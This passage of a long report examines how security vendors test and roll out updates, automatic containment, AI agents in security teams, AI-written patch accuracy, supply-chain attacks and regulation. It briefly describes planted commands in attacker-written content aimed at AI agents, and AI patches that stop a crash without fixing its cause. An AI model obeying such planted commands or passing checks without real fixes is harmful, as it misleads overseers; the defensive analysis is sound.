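Opponents of moving security tools out of the kernel say that the tools can monitor less from outside it. CrowdStrike gives the example of ransomware whose changes to files appear to Windows only as paging, the movement of data between memory and disk. Windows can hardly wait for a user-mode program to check these changes, since that program's own memory may be waiting on the disk. A user-mode tool also starts too late to detect malware that runs earliest during startup.

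The platform keeps Microsoft's own driver in the kernel, which removes part of this objection. DbgMan counted 45 kinds of event that the driver can report, including activity on pipes. Vendors load rules into the driver, which can block an action itself. But neither Microsoft's description nor DbgMan's list of events includes network traffic, and two of the five kernel drivers that Sophos uses intercept network activity. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, based on a kernel debugging session, also describes things the platform cannot do yet. The platform is for Windows 11, so it does not help CrowdStrike's customers on much older versions of Windows.

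The other objection is that attackers can disable user-mode tools more easily. An intruder with administrator rights can stop ordinary programs, but Windows shields specially approved security processes from this. DbgMan found that Microsoft's driver checks for that protection before it accepts commands. Attackers can also disable kernel agents. Symantec's *The BYOVD Epidemic* describes attackers who install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and use it to enter the kernel, where they can blind or kill security products. Hundreds of such drivers are in circulation. This weakens the case that kernel agents are safe, but a user-mode agent would be at least as exposed to an attacker who has reached the kernel.

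CrowdStrike also notes that some faults in user-mode security services can crash the whole machine. A rule that blocks a program Windows needs at startup could be just as bad, though Microsoft says the platform includes recovery mechanisms for this. A fault in Microsoft's shared driver could also affect the customers of every vendor that uses it, whereas customers of CrowdStrike's competitors kept working during the July 2024 outage.

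### Automatic rollback and kill switches

Automatic rollback adds no delay to a good update, because it acts only after monitoring finds a fault. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage would have lasted about four minutes instead of 25 if the first alert had triggered a rollback.

The software has to identify which change to reverse, which is hard when many changes go out in the same hour. It could also withdraw a good rule during an attack because of an unrelated fault. It cannot restore what a bad update has destroyed, such as the shortcuts that Defender deleted in January 2023.

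A kill switch takes seconds to use if staff know which rule is at fault and can reach the controls. Cloudflare's staff weren't practised at reaching them in 2019, and in December 2025 using a kill switch caused an outage. Vendors can reduce the risk of a kill switch causing an outage by switching each new kind of rule on and off during the test on real machines, which adds a few seconds. Only drills can show whether the right people can log in during an outage, and they don't delay updates.

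### Repairing computers that cannot start

None of this reaches a computer that crashes before it can connect to the vendor. Quick Machine Recovery, a Windows feature meant for that case, looks for a repair after repeated crashes. It is on by default in Windows 11 Home, but according to Microsoft it is off in the Pro and Enterprise editions, which large organisations generally use, until an administrator enables it. It needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later and a network connection, and Microsoft must first find and publish the right fix. Since one bad fix could reach every computer waiting for repair, Microsoft needs to test these fixes as carefully as any other update.

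Microsoft also offers point-in-time restore, which returns a computer to an earlier state within minutes. Because this includes the user's files, work saved since then may be lost.

### Delay added and failures prevented

The delays are estimates for a sound content update, and they assume that a vendor has already built the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Delay added | Known failures it could have prevented or reduced |
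|---|---|---|
| Loading the real file on test machines | 1 to 5 minutes | CrowdStrike 2024; Cloudflare November 2025; Cloudflare 2019 and December 2025 if the tests covered processor time and the old proxy |
| Running a new rule over legitimate files | A few minutes | Webroot 2017; Defender April 2026; McAfee 2010 with the right Windows version |
| Fuzzing in advance | None | CrowdStrike 2024; Cloudflare 2019 if the fuzzer measured running time |
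| Rule languages with limited running time | Under a second | Cloudflare 2019 |
| Memory-safe code | None | Cloudflare December 2025; CrowdStrike 2024 only with safe error handling |
| Machine-checked proof | None until the program changes | CrowdStrike 2024 and Cloudflare November 2025, with a correct specification |
| Range check with a safe response | None | CrowdStrike 2024; Cloudflare November 2025 |
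| Last good file | None | Cloudflare November 2025; CrowdStrike 2024 reduced to one crash per computer |
| Log-only mode | None for detection; 15 minutes or more for blocking | McAfee 2010; Webroot 2017; Defender January 2023 and April 2026 |
| Running outside the kernel | None | CrowdStrike 2024 reduced to a loss of protection |
| Automatic rollback | None | Cloudflare December 2025 cut from 25 minutes to about 4 |
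| Rehearsed kill switch | A few seconds to test | Cloudflare 2019 shortened; December 2025 prevented |
| Quick Machine Recovery | None | CrowdStrike 2024 repaired without most of the visits |

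## How should automated systems that act without approval be limited?

A security tool may cut a machine off the network, suspend an account, quarantine an email or install a fix without approval. Vendors can test detection rules before release and send them out in stages, but those precautions do not cover these automatic actions. The tool may work exactly as its makers intended and still act on the wrong target. Because a person often can't approve the action in time, the organisation has to decide beforehand what the tool may do, to which systems and how fast.

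### From signal to action

Microsoft has published a timeline of an automatic response to an attack on the direct-selling company QNET. An employee opened a malicious file, which used mshta, a legitimate Windows program, to fetch more code from the attacker's server.

At 09:23:20, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts. One had detected suspicious commands, and the other had matched a pattern of activity typical of real attacks. Defender combined the alerts into a single incident and assessed how far the attack had gone. The malicious code was already running on one computer, with no sign that it had spread, so isolating that computer was the action most likely to stop it. Defender selected this action at 09:25:02, started the isolation at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. The computer could then communicate only with Defender's own service.

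The whole sequence took 128 seconds from the first alert, including the 102 seconds Defender took to reach a decision. The attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before that alert, because Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22. However, another table in the same account puts the opening at about 09:23.

An analyst already watching the screen might have done the same job in ten minutes. That would have been fast enough against the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures, but even Defender would have been too slow against the fastest.

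The number of alerts is a bigger obstacle to approving each action. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert and 100 alerts arrive at once, the last one waits more than eight hours. Attackers who use AI make such a queue more likely. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that these attackers' tools increase both the number of organisations they target and the variety of routes they try. An analyst facing such a queue may also start approving everything, which makes the approval step useless. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) argues that companies will soon run thousands of AI agents, and that putting a person in the loop isn't always the right safeguard.

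### How accurate is automatic containment?

The main published figure comes from the vendor, Microsoft. It reports that the detectors behind Defender's containment actions have a precision (the share of detections that are real attacks) of at least 99% on real customer data. Microsoft decides which detections were real by combining machine-learning results, signals from its other products and the judgement of its experts, so some of the evidence for the figure comes from software similar to the software under test.

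trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a security blog's analysis of Microsoft's documents, points out that 99% is a standard for each detector and not a false-alarm rate for any particular customer. Microsoft had published no overall false-alarm figures when the analysis appeared in May.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector watches a million machines, attackers break into ten of them each day, and the detector catches 99% of the break-ins. To reach 99% precision, it can raise only one false alarm every ten days, or one per ten million machines per day. If attacks halve and the detector stays the same, its precision falls to 98%. An organisation that attackers rarely target should expect a larger share of its containments to be mistakes.

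An average can also hide a single large mistake. If Defender contained 100,000 machines in a year and 1,000 of them were not compromised, its precision would be 99%. Those 1,000 could be spread across 1,000 companies that each lose the use of one laptop for an hour, or they could all be contained at one hospital on the same morning.

### When automatic defence blocked the wrong people

On the weekend of 19 and 20 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft Entra ID, which manages logins to Microsoft's cloud, had locked users out. Entra had flagged the users as high risk because their passwords had supposedly leaked. Some of the affected accounts had unique passwords, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

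Suspicion fell on MACE Credential Revocation, a new Entra app that handles warnings about leaked credentials. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), written by an administrator who lost access, reports that the app appeared in the author's system at 05:00 that Saturday. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, Microsoft instead blamed a mistake in its internal logging of login tokens, which keep users signed in. When Microsoft cancelled the tokens it had logged, it accidentally generated leaked-password alerts.

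Microsoft said the false alerts occurred during a five-hour period on Sunday 20 April, a day after the administrator's own lockout. One administrator quoted by TechRadar counted about half a dozen blocked accounts. Staff restored access by marking the affected users as safe.

The alerts came from a clean-up procedure, so a more accurate password-leak detector would not have helped. Requiring a second, independent sign of trouble, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, probably would have helped. In the QNET case, Defender had alerts from two engines before it acted.

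Mail filters make similar mistakes on a larger scale. In February 2026 Microsoft changed a rule that looks for suspicious web addresses in emails, to catch more sophisticated phishing, and the new rule quarantined legitimate messages. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) dates the problem from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 on 12 February, about seven and a half days. Microsoft said only that it affected "some users". Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) quotes Microsoft attributing the error to its "ever-evolving criteria" for identifying suspicious mail.

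Microsoft eventually released the quarantined messages, which technically undid the mistake, but an invoice or a job offer that arrives a week late may be useless.

Attackers can also provoke these mistakes. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could imitate the signs of a serious intrusion so that the victim's defences cut off the victim's own access.

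### AI agents in security teams

Defender's containment software chooses from a short list of actions that Microsoft built. An AI agent has more freedom. It is a language model that reads the alerts, decides what to do next and operates other programs to do it.

Vendors now sell AI agents that contain attacks as well as investigate them. One released in July acts by itself against account takeovers in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). In November, Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* proposed a design for defence by AI agents under central controls. Gibson's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) reports that many customers are still working out how far AI may respond without approval for each step.

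In May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend that a person approve any action that has a high impact or is difficult to reverse, such as a system reset, an outbound network connection or the deletion of critical records. If an AI agent asks to delete logs, a person should review the request first, presumably because an intruder who controlled the agent would want to erase the evidence. The agencies also advise operators to compare the agent's reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.

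Isolating an office laptop is usually easy to reverse, so the guidance seems to allow software to do it alone. In its November alert, CISA told organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. CISA meant human staff, but software can work from the same list of actions.

Operators should enforce an AI agent's limits through its permissions, because instructions to the model are less reliable. An AI agent that investigates attacks has to read emails, file names and web pages that attackers wrote, and these may contain commands aimed at the model. If the agent's account has no permission to delete logs, a planted command cannot make it delete them.

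### How often are AI-written patches correct?

A wrong patch is harder to notice than a wrong isolation, because the program may keep running and give bad results. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test of AI-written patches, tested 11 AI agents on fixing 213 flaws in 32 open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and a report of where it crashed.

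Earlier tests used published flaws, so a model could reproduce a fix it had seen in training. On one older benchmark, about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were nearly identical to the developers' own fixes. Earlier tests also often checked only whether the original input still crashed the program, and an agent can pass that check by blocking the crash without removing its cause.

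*PatchBench* therefore moves old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrites the surrounding code, so a remembered patch no longer fits. It uses only flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. The researchers tested each patch on many variations of the crashing input. They also ran it on harmless inputs, compared the results with those of a hand-checked correct patch, and ran the project's own tests.

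| AI agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all the crash variations | Kept normal behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

About 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed another check. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and increasing the budget up to fivefold barely improved the results.

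In one example from the older benchmark, an AI agent's patch looked right but was wrong. mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, should pack a function call's arguments into a single list when there are 15 or more. A wrong number in one line left them unpacked in some cases, so the code that ran next mistook an ordinary value for the list and read the wrong memory. The agent stopped the crash by adding a check where it occurred, but mruby still failed to pack the arguments. Similar operations could still crash, and if the first argument was a list, the program would continue with the wrong data without warning.

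*PatchBench* is harder than everyday patching because it leaves out flaws whose fix lies near the crash. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 models that AISI tested, would probably score higher, since the two OpenHands rows in the table show a gain of 16 percentage points from changing only the model. But the researchers' tests cannot try every input, so some patches that passed may still be wrong.

In 2025 the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, built systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches by one finalist, Team Atlanta, and by Claude Code. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 16% to 38% were incorrect. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined fixes by Llama 3.3, an older open model, for ordinary software bugs. The most common security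 flaw in these fixes appeared 79 times and could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

Li and Paxson found far fewer faults in human-written security fixes. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the human patches had been through whatever review their projects required and the flaws they fixed were not chosen for difficulty.

An organisation can automate some of *PatchBench*'s checks. The researchers generated their test inputs with about 20 minutes of fuzzing per flaw. The check on normal behaviour is harder to copy because it needs a correct patch to compare against, which is what the organisation wants the AI agent to write. The organisation could compare against the unpatched program instead, but a correct fix sometimes changes normal results, as it would in mruby. On these figures, an AI agent can write and test a patch unaided, but a person should review it before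 release, and it should then go through a staged rollout like any other code.

### A list of actions approved in advance

Since staff cannot review each containment, they can review the policy that governs it. The policy lists the actions that software may take alone, and the main test for inclusion is how easily staff can undo them. One that is consistent with the joint guidance might look like this:

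| Action | How staff undo it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Release it from a console, usually in minutes | None beforehand |
| Suspend an ordinary user's account | Reactivate it, usually in minutes | None beforehand |
| Block selected connections to a login server | Remove the block | None beforehand, if staff have tested it |
| Isolate a login server, or suspend every administrator | Release them, after an outage | A person |
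| Install an AI-written patch | Roll back, though data may have changed | A person, then a staged rollout |
| Delete files, logs or accounts | Perhaps impossible | A person |

The table includes the word "usually" because staff can lose contact with an isolated machine. trackr.live notes that a computer that sends all its traffic through a company's private network connection cannot reach Defender's service once Defender isolates it. Staff then need another way to release it, and they should test the release procedure before they switch on isolation.

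Some systems are too important to isolate completely. Microsoft Defender fully isolates only office workstations. On servers that check logins, look up network names or assign network addresses, it blocks only particular connections and leaves essential functions running. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes this as containment according to the device's role.

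Customers can also exempt machines altogether. trackr.live gives the examples of a trading-floor workstation and a tablet in an operating theatre. It recommends that business managers draw up the list, because the security team alone cannot judge what the organisation can do without. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. An attacker who finds an exempt machine has a safe place to work from, so the list should be short and staff should watch those machines closely.

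Automation settings can be misleading. Microsoft lets customers choose a level of automation for each group of devices, but at the "Semi" level, Defender can still contain a device during an attack without approval. To prevent this, a customer has to choose "no automated response".

### Replaying a detector against past data

Before a detector is allowed to act without approval, its makers can run it on recorded activity and count how often it would have contained an uncompromised machine. Microsoft does something similar when it runs new detectors in a log-only audit mode and gradually releases only those that meet its standard.

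Showing that a detector is accurate enough takes a lot of data. The detector in the earlier example needed a false-alarm rate of no more than one per ten million machines per day. By the statistical rule of three, its makers would need about 30 million machine-days without a false alarm to be 95% sure it met that limit, such as a month of records from a million machines. A large vendor can collect this much data, but a single company writing its own rules generally can't, so it should start with alerts only.

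Replaying a week of ordinary mail through the new address rule would probably have exposed Microsoft's mistake of February 2026. A similar test would not have prevented the Entra lockouts, because the alerts came from an operation that was not in any past data.

### A false alarm on 5,000 machines

A rate limit reduces the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5,000 of a company's machines. Without a limit, the software could isolate all of them within minutes, probably including those of the staff who would have to release them. With a limit of 20 per minute, it would need a little over four hours.

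The software can also alert the staff on duty as soon as the queue becomes abnormally long. In this case 4,980 machines are still waiting after the first minute. The damage then depends on how quickly somebody stops the detector:

| Staff stop it after | Machines isolated | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 12% |
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 24% |

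If releasing a machine by hand takes one minute, the repair takes five hours of work when someone responds in 15 minutes, compared with 83 hours if all 5,000 machines are affected. The company can also make the software stop after 100 machines until a person allows it to continue. This limits the damage to 2% of machines even if nobody answers the alert for hours. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker based on the same principle after its February 2026 outage.

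Automatic expiry also limits how many machines can be offline at once. If each isolation ends after an hour unless the software renews it, and renewals count towards the limit of 20 per minute, no more than 1,200 machines can be offline at any time. In the QNET case, Defender's isolation had a built-in release for this reason. However, an attacker who still has a foothold on a machine can wait for the hour to pass. Software should therefore renew an isolation when it has new evidence, and a person should examine the machine before the last renewal runs out.

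Containment can also end by accident. Microsoft warns that some companies run scripts that regularly reactivate every current employee's account, which could restore an account that Defender had just suspended.

The limit also slows the response to real attacks. Take a worm that doubles every ten minutes. Once it has about 290 machines, it infects roughly 20 more each minute, which is as many as the limit lets the software isolate. If containment starts later than that, the worm spreads faster than the software can contain it. The on-duty staff therefore need the authority to raise the limit and enough practice to do so quickly.

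A flood of false alarms can also delay the response to a real one. If one of the 5,000 machines has an intruder and the software works through the queue in random order, that machine waits two hours on average. An attacker could create the flood on purpose. Giving each detector its own limit largely solves this, because a faulty detector then uses up only its own allowance without slowing the others. The software should first handle machines that several detectors have flagged.

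### Review afterwards

Staff can still examine every automatic action once the danger has passed. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Defender labels the incidents where it intervened and shows which users and devices it contained, and staff can release them from the same screen. If reviewers find that a detector was wrong, they can return it to alert-only mode until its makers correct it.

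One organisation is unlikely to learn how accurate a detector is from its own reviews. As a rule of thumb, a customer would have to review about 300 containments without finding a mistake to be 95% sure that at least 99% of the detector's containments are correct. At ten containments a year, that would take 30 years. A vendor can collect that many reviews from its thousands of customers in weeks, so customers depend on vendors to publish how many automatic actions their systems took and how many customers reversed.

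## Who decides how fast an update is installed, and what do the rules require?

Customers can control how fast their computers install an update only if the vendor lets them. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its agent but not Rapid Response Content, its frequent releases of detection rules. One of those releases caused that month's crash. Vendors have since added controls. Microsoft and several governments have issued rules or advice on testing and releasing updates, but few mention detection rules.

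### Why holding back the agent did not help in 2024

Mount Holyoke College, which uses Falcon, has published a guide to the agent's settings. By default, a computer runs the second-newest version, known as N-1, which is usually not much more than 30 days old. Administrators can choose a newer or older version, including a long-term one that changes only in June and December. CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the newest to keep its breach warranty, which covers certain costs of a break-in. CrowdStrike (2026) offers that warranty only to customers of its Falcon Complete service.

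In July 2024 a customer could follow this advice and still have their computers crash. The faulty rule affected every Windows agent from version 7.11 onwards, which was almost five months old by then, so computers on N-1 and N-2 crashed too. Spending weeks testing each new agent version would not have helped, because the rule reached the test computers at the same time as all the others.

### The controls customers have now

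CrowdStrike announced within three weeks of the crash that customers would get more control over content updates, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* (2024). Administrators can now delay content by a fixed period of one to 72 hours after its general release, and can set a different delay for each category of content and each group of computers. They can also pause all content except what CrowdStrike classes as system-critical.

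CrowdStrike's example of a cautious policy for critical systems delays content for the agent's own operations by 72 hours, system-critical content by 48 and vulnerability management content by 24, but does not delay "rapid response" content. Administrators should check what rapid response content includes before they copy the example. In its documentation, CrowdStrike describes it as content for allowing and blocking listed items, and does not say which category now covers the kind of rule that crashed Windows in 2024.

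Other vendors offer similar choices. Microsoft's most cautious channel for Defender, which waits 48 hours, applies to monthly code updates, and customers have fewer options for daily detection updates. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, lets administrators set a waiting period for new threat signatures and has recommended up to 48 hours on networks where an outage would be especially harmful.

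No vendor seems to have published how many customers use these controls. CrowdStrike described its own in detail a year after the crash but gave no usage figures. If most customers never change the settings, the vendor's defaults still determine how fast most computers update.

### Should customers set the delay?

The customer knows things the vendor doesn't, such as which computer runs an operating theatre and which two servers do the same job and so should be updated on different schedules.

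Even a short delay can keep a faulty update off a computer. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so a computer set to wait two hours would not have received it, although one set to wait an hour would have. Webroot withdrew its bad rule of 2017 after 13 minutes. However, a two-hour delay leaves the computer without each new rule for two more hours, about twice the exposure added by the hour-long staged rollout in the earlier example.

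As with ordinary patches, that protection depends on other people installing the update first. A vendor therefore needs enough machines in its early rings before it can safely offer everyone else a delay.

The main argument against customer control is that many customers will fall behind on updates. Organisations already decide when to install ordinary patches, and Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws in 2025. A computer with paused or pinned content gets no new rules until somebody changes the setting. At 11 updates a day, it would be missing about 1,000 after three months.

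Few customers can test rules properly either. Testing 11 updates a day for half an hour each, including weekends, would take 38.5 hours a week, a full-time job for one person. The tester usually couldn't see what the rule was meant to detect, only whether the computer kept working. The vendor can do the same check once for all its customers.

For most organisations, a short automatic delay on updates to their most important computers makes more sense than testing each rule or pausing updates. They also need a few ordinary computers on early access, as Microsoft advises for Defender, and someone to check those before the important ones update.

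### When the update is the attack

An automatic update channel can install new code on every customer's computer, often with high privileges, so attackers want to control it. Delaying installation therefore protects against malicious updates as well as faulty ones. Two cases from 2026 show how much difference a delay makes.

#### eScan, January 2026

eScan is an antivirus program made by the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. Attackers got into one of its regional update servers and replaced a component called `reload.exe` with malware, which the server delivered to customers automatically on 20 January. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) counted hundreds of computers that the malware had tried to infect, mostly in South Asia. Kaspersky sells a competing product, and saw only computers that report to it, so the total may have been higher.

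The malware tampered with eScan to stop it from receiving further updates. It then wrote the current date into eScan's settings, so the program appeared to be up to date. MicroWorld could not repair those computers with another update and had to give customers a separate clean-up tool on request.

The compromised server distributed the malicious file for about two hours, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). MicroWorld said it isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its whole update system offline for more than eight hours. A staged rollout by the vendor might not have helped, because the attackers put their file directly on a server that customers' computers trusted. A four-hour delay would probably have kept the malware off a customer's computers, but only if the eScan program on each computer enforced the delay.

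Checking the malicious file's digital signature would have been simpler and faster. A signature shows who made a file and whether anyone has changed it, and this one was invalid. If the update program had refused files without a valid signature from MicroWorld, it would have rejected the file in a fraction of a second.

#### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, searches software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically each time they build a program, in an environment that holds passwords and access keys. In late February attackers stole an access token from the project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers used on 19 March to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4.

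Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that this version was available for about three hours and 20 minutes. An altered companion tool collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers, then ran the real scan, and users saw the results they expected. Microsoft (2026) found that the same campaign later spread to other tools, including the security scanner KICS and the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden.

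Aqua's paid product never included the malicious version. Aqua builds that product separately and adopts open-source releases late, after reviewing the code. This is good evidence for waiting, although it comes from Aqua, whose credentials the attackers used.

However, waiting to adopt new versions did not protect everyone. The attackers also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the companion tool to point to malicious code. A team that had used the same old version for a year would have run the malware the next time it built its software. Aqua recommends that developers refer to code by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, because an attacker can't move a hash to different code.

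Staged rollout catches faults that monitoring can measure, such as crashes and errors. The Trivy malware caused neither, so the first machines to receive it would have looked healthy. Delaying installation helps against such an attack because it gives researchers time to find the malicious code, but they sometimes need far longer than a few hours. In 2020 the network-management company SolarWinds sent customers properly signed updates containing a hidden back door, and nobody publicly reported it for about nine months, which is longer than any customer could hold back security updates.

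### Microsoft's conditions for security vendors

Microsoft sets the strictest requirement for staged release. Version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its programme for companies that make security products for Windows, requires members to release updates gradually using deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans.

David Weston told CRN in 2025 that a vendor "can't be a partner" if it can't meet the requirements, and that it loses access to the programme's systems. Losing access would probably seriously damage a company that sells Windows antivirus software. In practice, Microsoft was patient with vendors that had not finished, some of which needed to change their code or product designs. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said his company had met all the new standards.

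Microsoft did not mention an exemption for urgent content when it described the requirements. Weston gave a bad antivirus signature as an example of a fault that rings would keep from spreading, so the obligation presumably covers detection rules. But the announcement sets no minimum ring size or minimum time between rings. A vendor could apparently comply by sending an urgent rule to a small group for five minutes and then to everybody.

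Microsoft is an awkward regulator because it sells Defender in competition with the programme's members. Weston said that Microsoft treats Defender like any other vendor's product. The programme also covers only Windows, so it does not apply to a firewall like Cloudflare's.

### What governments require

The 2024 guide from CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre covers similar topics to MVI 3.0, but it is only advice to software makers. EU laws are binding and divide responsibility between the organisations that use software and the companies that make it.

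The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (unrelated to Google's DORA research programme) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to take a risk-based approach to recording, testing, assessing and approving changes to their systems. The Commission's detailed rules let a firm make an emergency change before assessing and approving it, with adequate safeguards. They also require firms to set deadlines for installing patches and to escalate any missed deadline.

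A bank could not realistically approve 11 detection rules a day one by one. Because the Act is risk-based, the bank can probably approve the whole category in advance, after examining how the vendor tests its rules and how the bank would recover from a bad one. Supervisors may come to expect more for the bank's most important systems.

Under the Act, EU authorities also directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including Microsoft but not CrowdStrike or Cloudflare. A supplier that ignores the authorities can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

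Companies like Cloudflare come under a different set of rules, which the Commission issued in October 2024 under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The rules cover cloud providers, content delivery networks and companies that manage security for others. These companies have to test security patches before installing them on live systems, and install them within a reasonable time. They also have to assess configuration changes and, depending on the risk, test them. In an emergency a company may depart from its normal procedure, but it has to document the result and explain why it did so. Cloudflare would find it hard to justify its 2019 outage this way, because its engineer used the emergency route for a routine firewall rule.

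The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. They will have to fix flaws without delay, test their products' security regularly and distribute updates securely. Where appropriate, manufacturers will have to install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to postpone them or opt out. The Act's introduction says that this default does not apply where users would not expect it, such as in professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

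These provisions concern flaws in the product itself. A detection rule usually protects against attacks on other software, so the Act does not clearly require vendors to send rules automatically or let customers delay them. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident, including one that could put malicious code into its product. An attack like the one on eScan's update channel would now trigger that duty if the product was on sale in the EU.

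| Rule | Whom it binds | How authorities or Microsoft enforce it | Urgent content updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVI 3.0 | Security vendors in Microsoft's programme | Loss of membership and access | No published exemption |
| CISA, FBI and Australian guide | Nobody; it advises software makers | No enforcement | A vendor may choose a faster pace for urgent fixes |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU financial firms, and suppliers designated as critical | Financial supervisors; penalties | Firms may approve emergency changes afterwards |
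| NIS2 rules of October 2024 | Cloud, content delivery and managed security companies, among others | National authorities; for the most important companies, maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Companies may depart from normal procedure if they document why |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | National authorities; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | No specific provision |

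None of these requirements exempts urgent detection rules by name. Those that provide for emergencies allow a faster or later check, which is quite different from CrowdStrike's old practice of sending every routine detection rule to all customers in one session.

### Who pays for a bad update?

Court cases could also push vendors towards more testing, but so far they have cost CrowdStrike little. Delta Air Lines sued the company in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. Delta had cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). (The figure of 5,078 cancellations worldwide, quoted earlier, must therefore cover only part of the disruption.)

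CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing, routine quality checks or staging, and installed it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike's own analysis describes months of earlier tests on the Template Type and an automatic check of the July rule, so it is an exaggeration to say there was no testing. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* quotes the judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, noting Delta's narrower argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. That argument is much harder to answer, and CrowdStrike's account of the fault supports it.

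In May 2025 Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass but dismissed several others, including product liability and deceptive business practices. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling did not establish that the remaining claims were true.

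The trespass claim is about whether a customer who agrees to run an agent, and perhaps holds back new versions of it, has also agreed to receive any new rule at any time. If Delta wins on this point, vendors will probably ask for more explicit permission in their contracts. That wouldn't necessarily give customers a real choice, since they might still have to accept the terms to buy the product.

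The gross negligence claim could determine how much Delta can recover. Delta's contract limits CrowdStrike's liability to an amount in the "single-digit millions" of dollars, but proof of gross negligence or wilful misconduct would override the limit, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. If the limit holds, Delta could recover less than 2% of the losses it claims. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management, a trade magazine, that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, and that a customer's legal costs can exceed what it wins.

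CrowdStrike denies gross negligence and has sued Delta in return. It blames the length of the disruption on the airline's outdated systems and says Delta turned down offers of help. Other airlines recovered faster. That could reduce any damages, but it does not affect whether CrowdStrike should have tested the rule.

Delta's case was still in the evidence-gathering stage when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending on 30 April 2026. A federal court in Texas dismissed the claims of passengers who sued over cancelled flights, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Courts also dismissed the lawsuits that shareholders brought on CrowdStrike's behalf against its executives and directors. CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers. It calls the amounts immaterial and expects its insurance to cover them in full.

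The company spent $18.1 million on the incident that quarter, after insurance, about 1.3% of its revenue. Revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, so the crash does not seem to have driven away many customers. On these figures, the prospect of paying damages gives a vendor only a weak reason to test more carefully. A large judgment for Delta would change that, and so might pressure from insurers, who have begun to argue over who bears the loss. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a court that it owes United nothing for the outage because third parties have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

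### Can organisations meet patching deadlines and still test?

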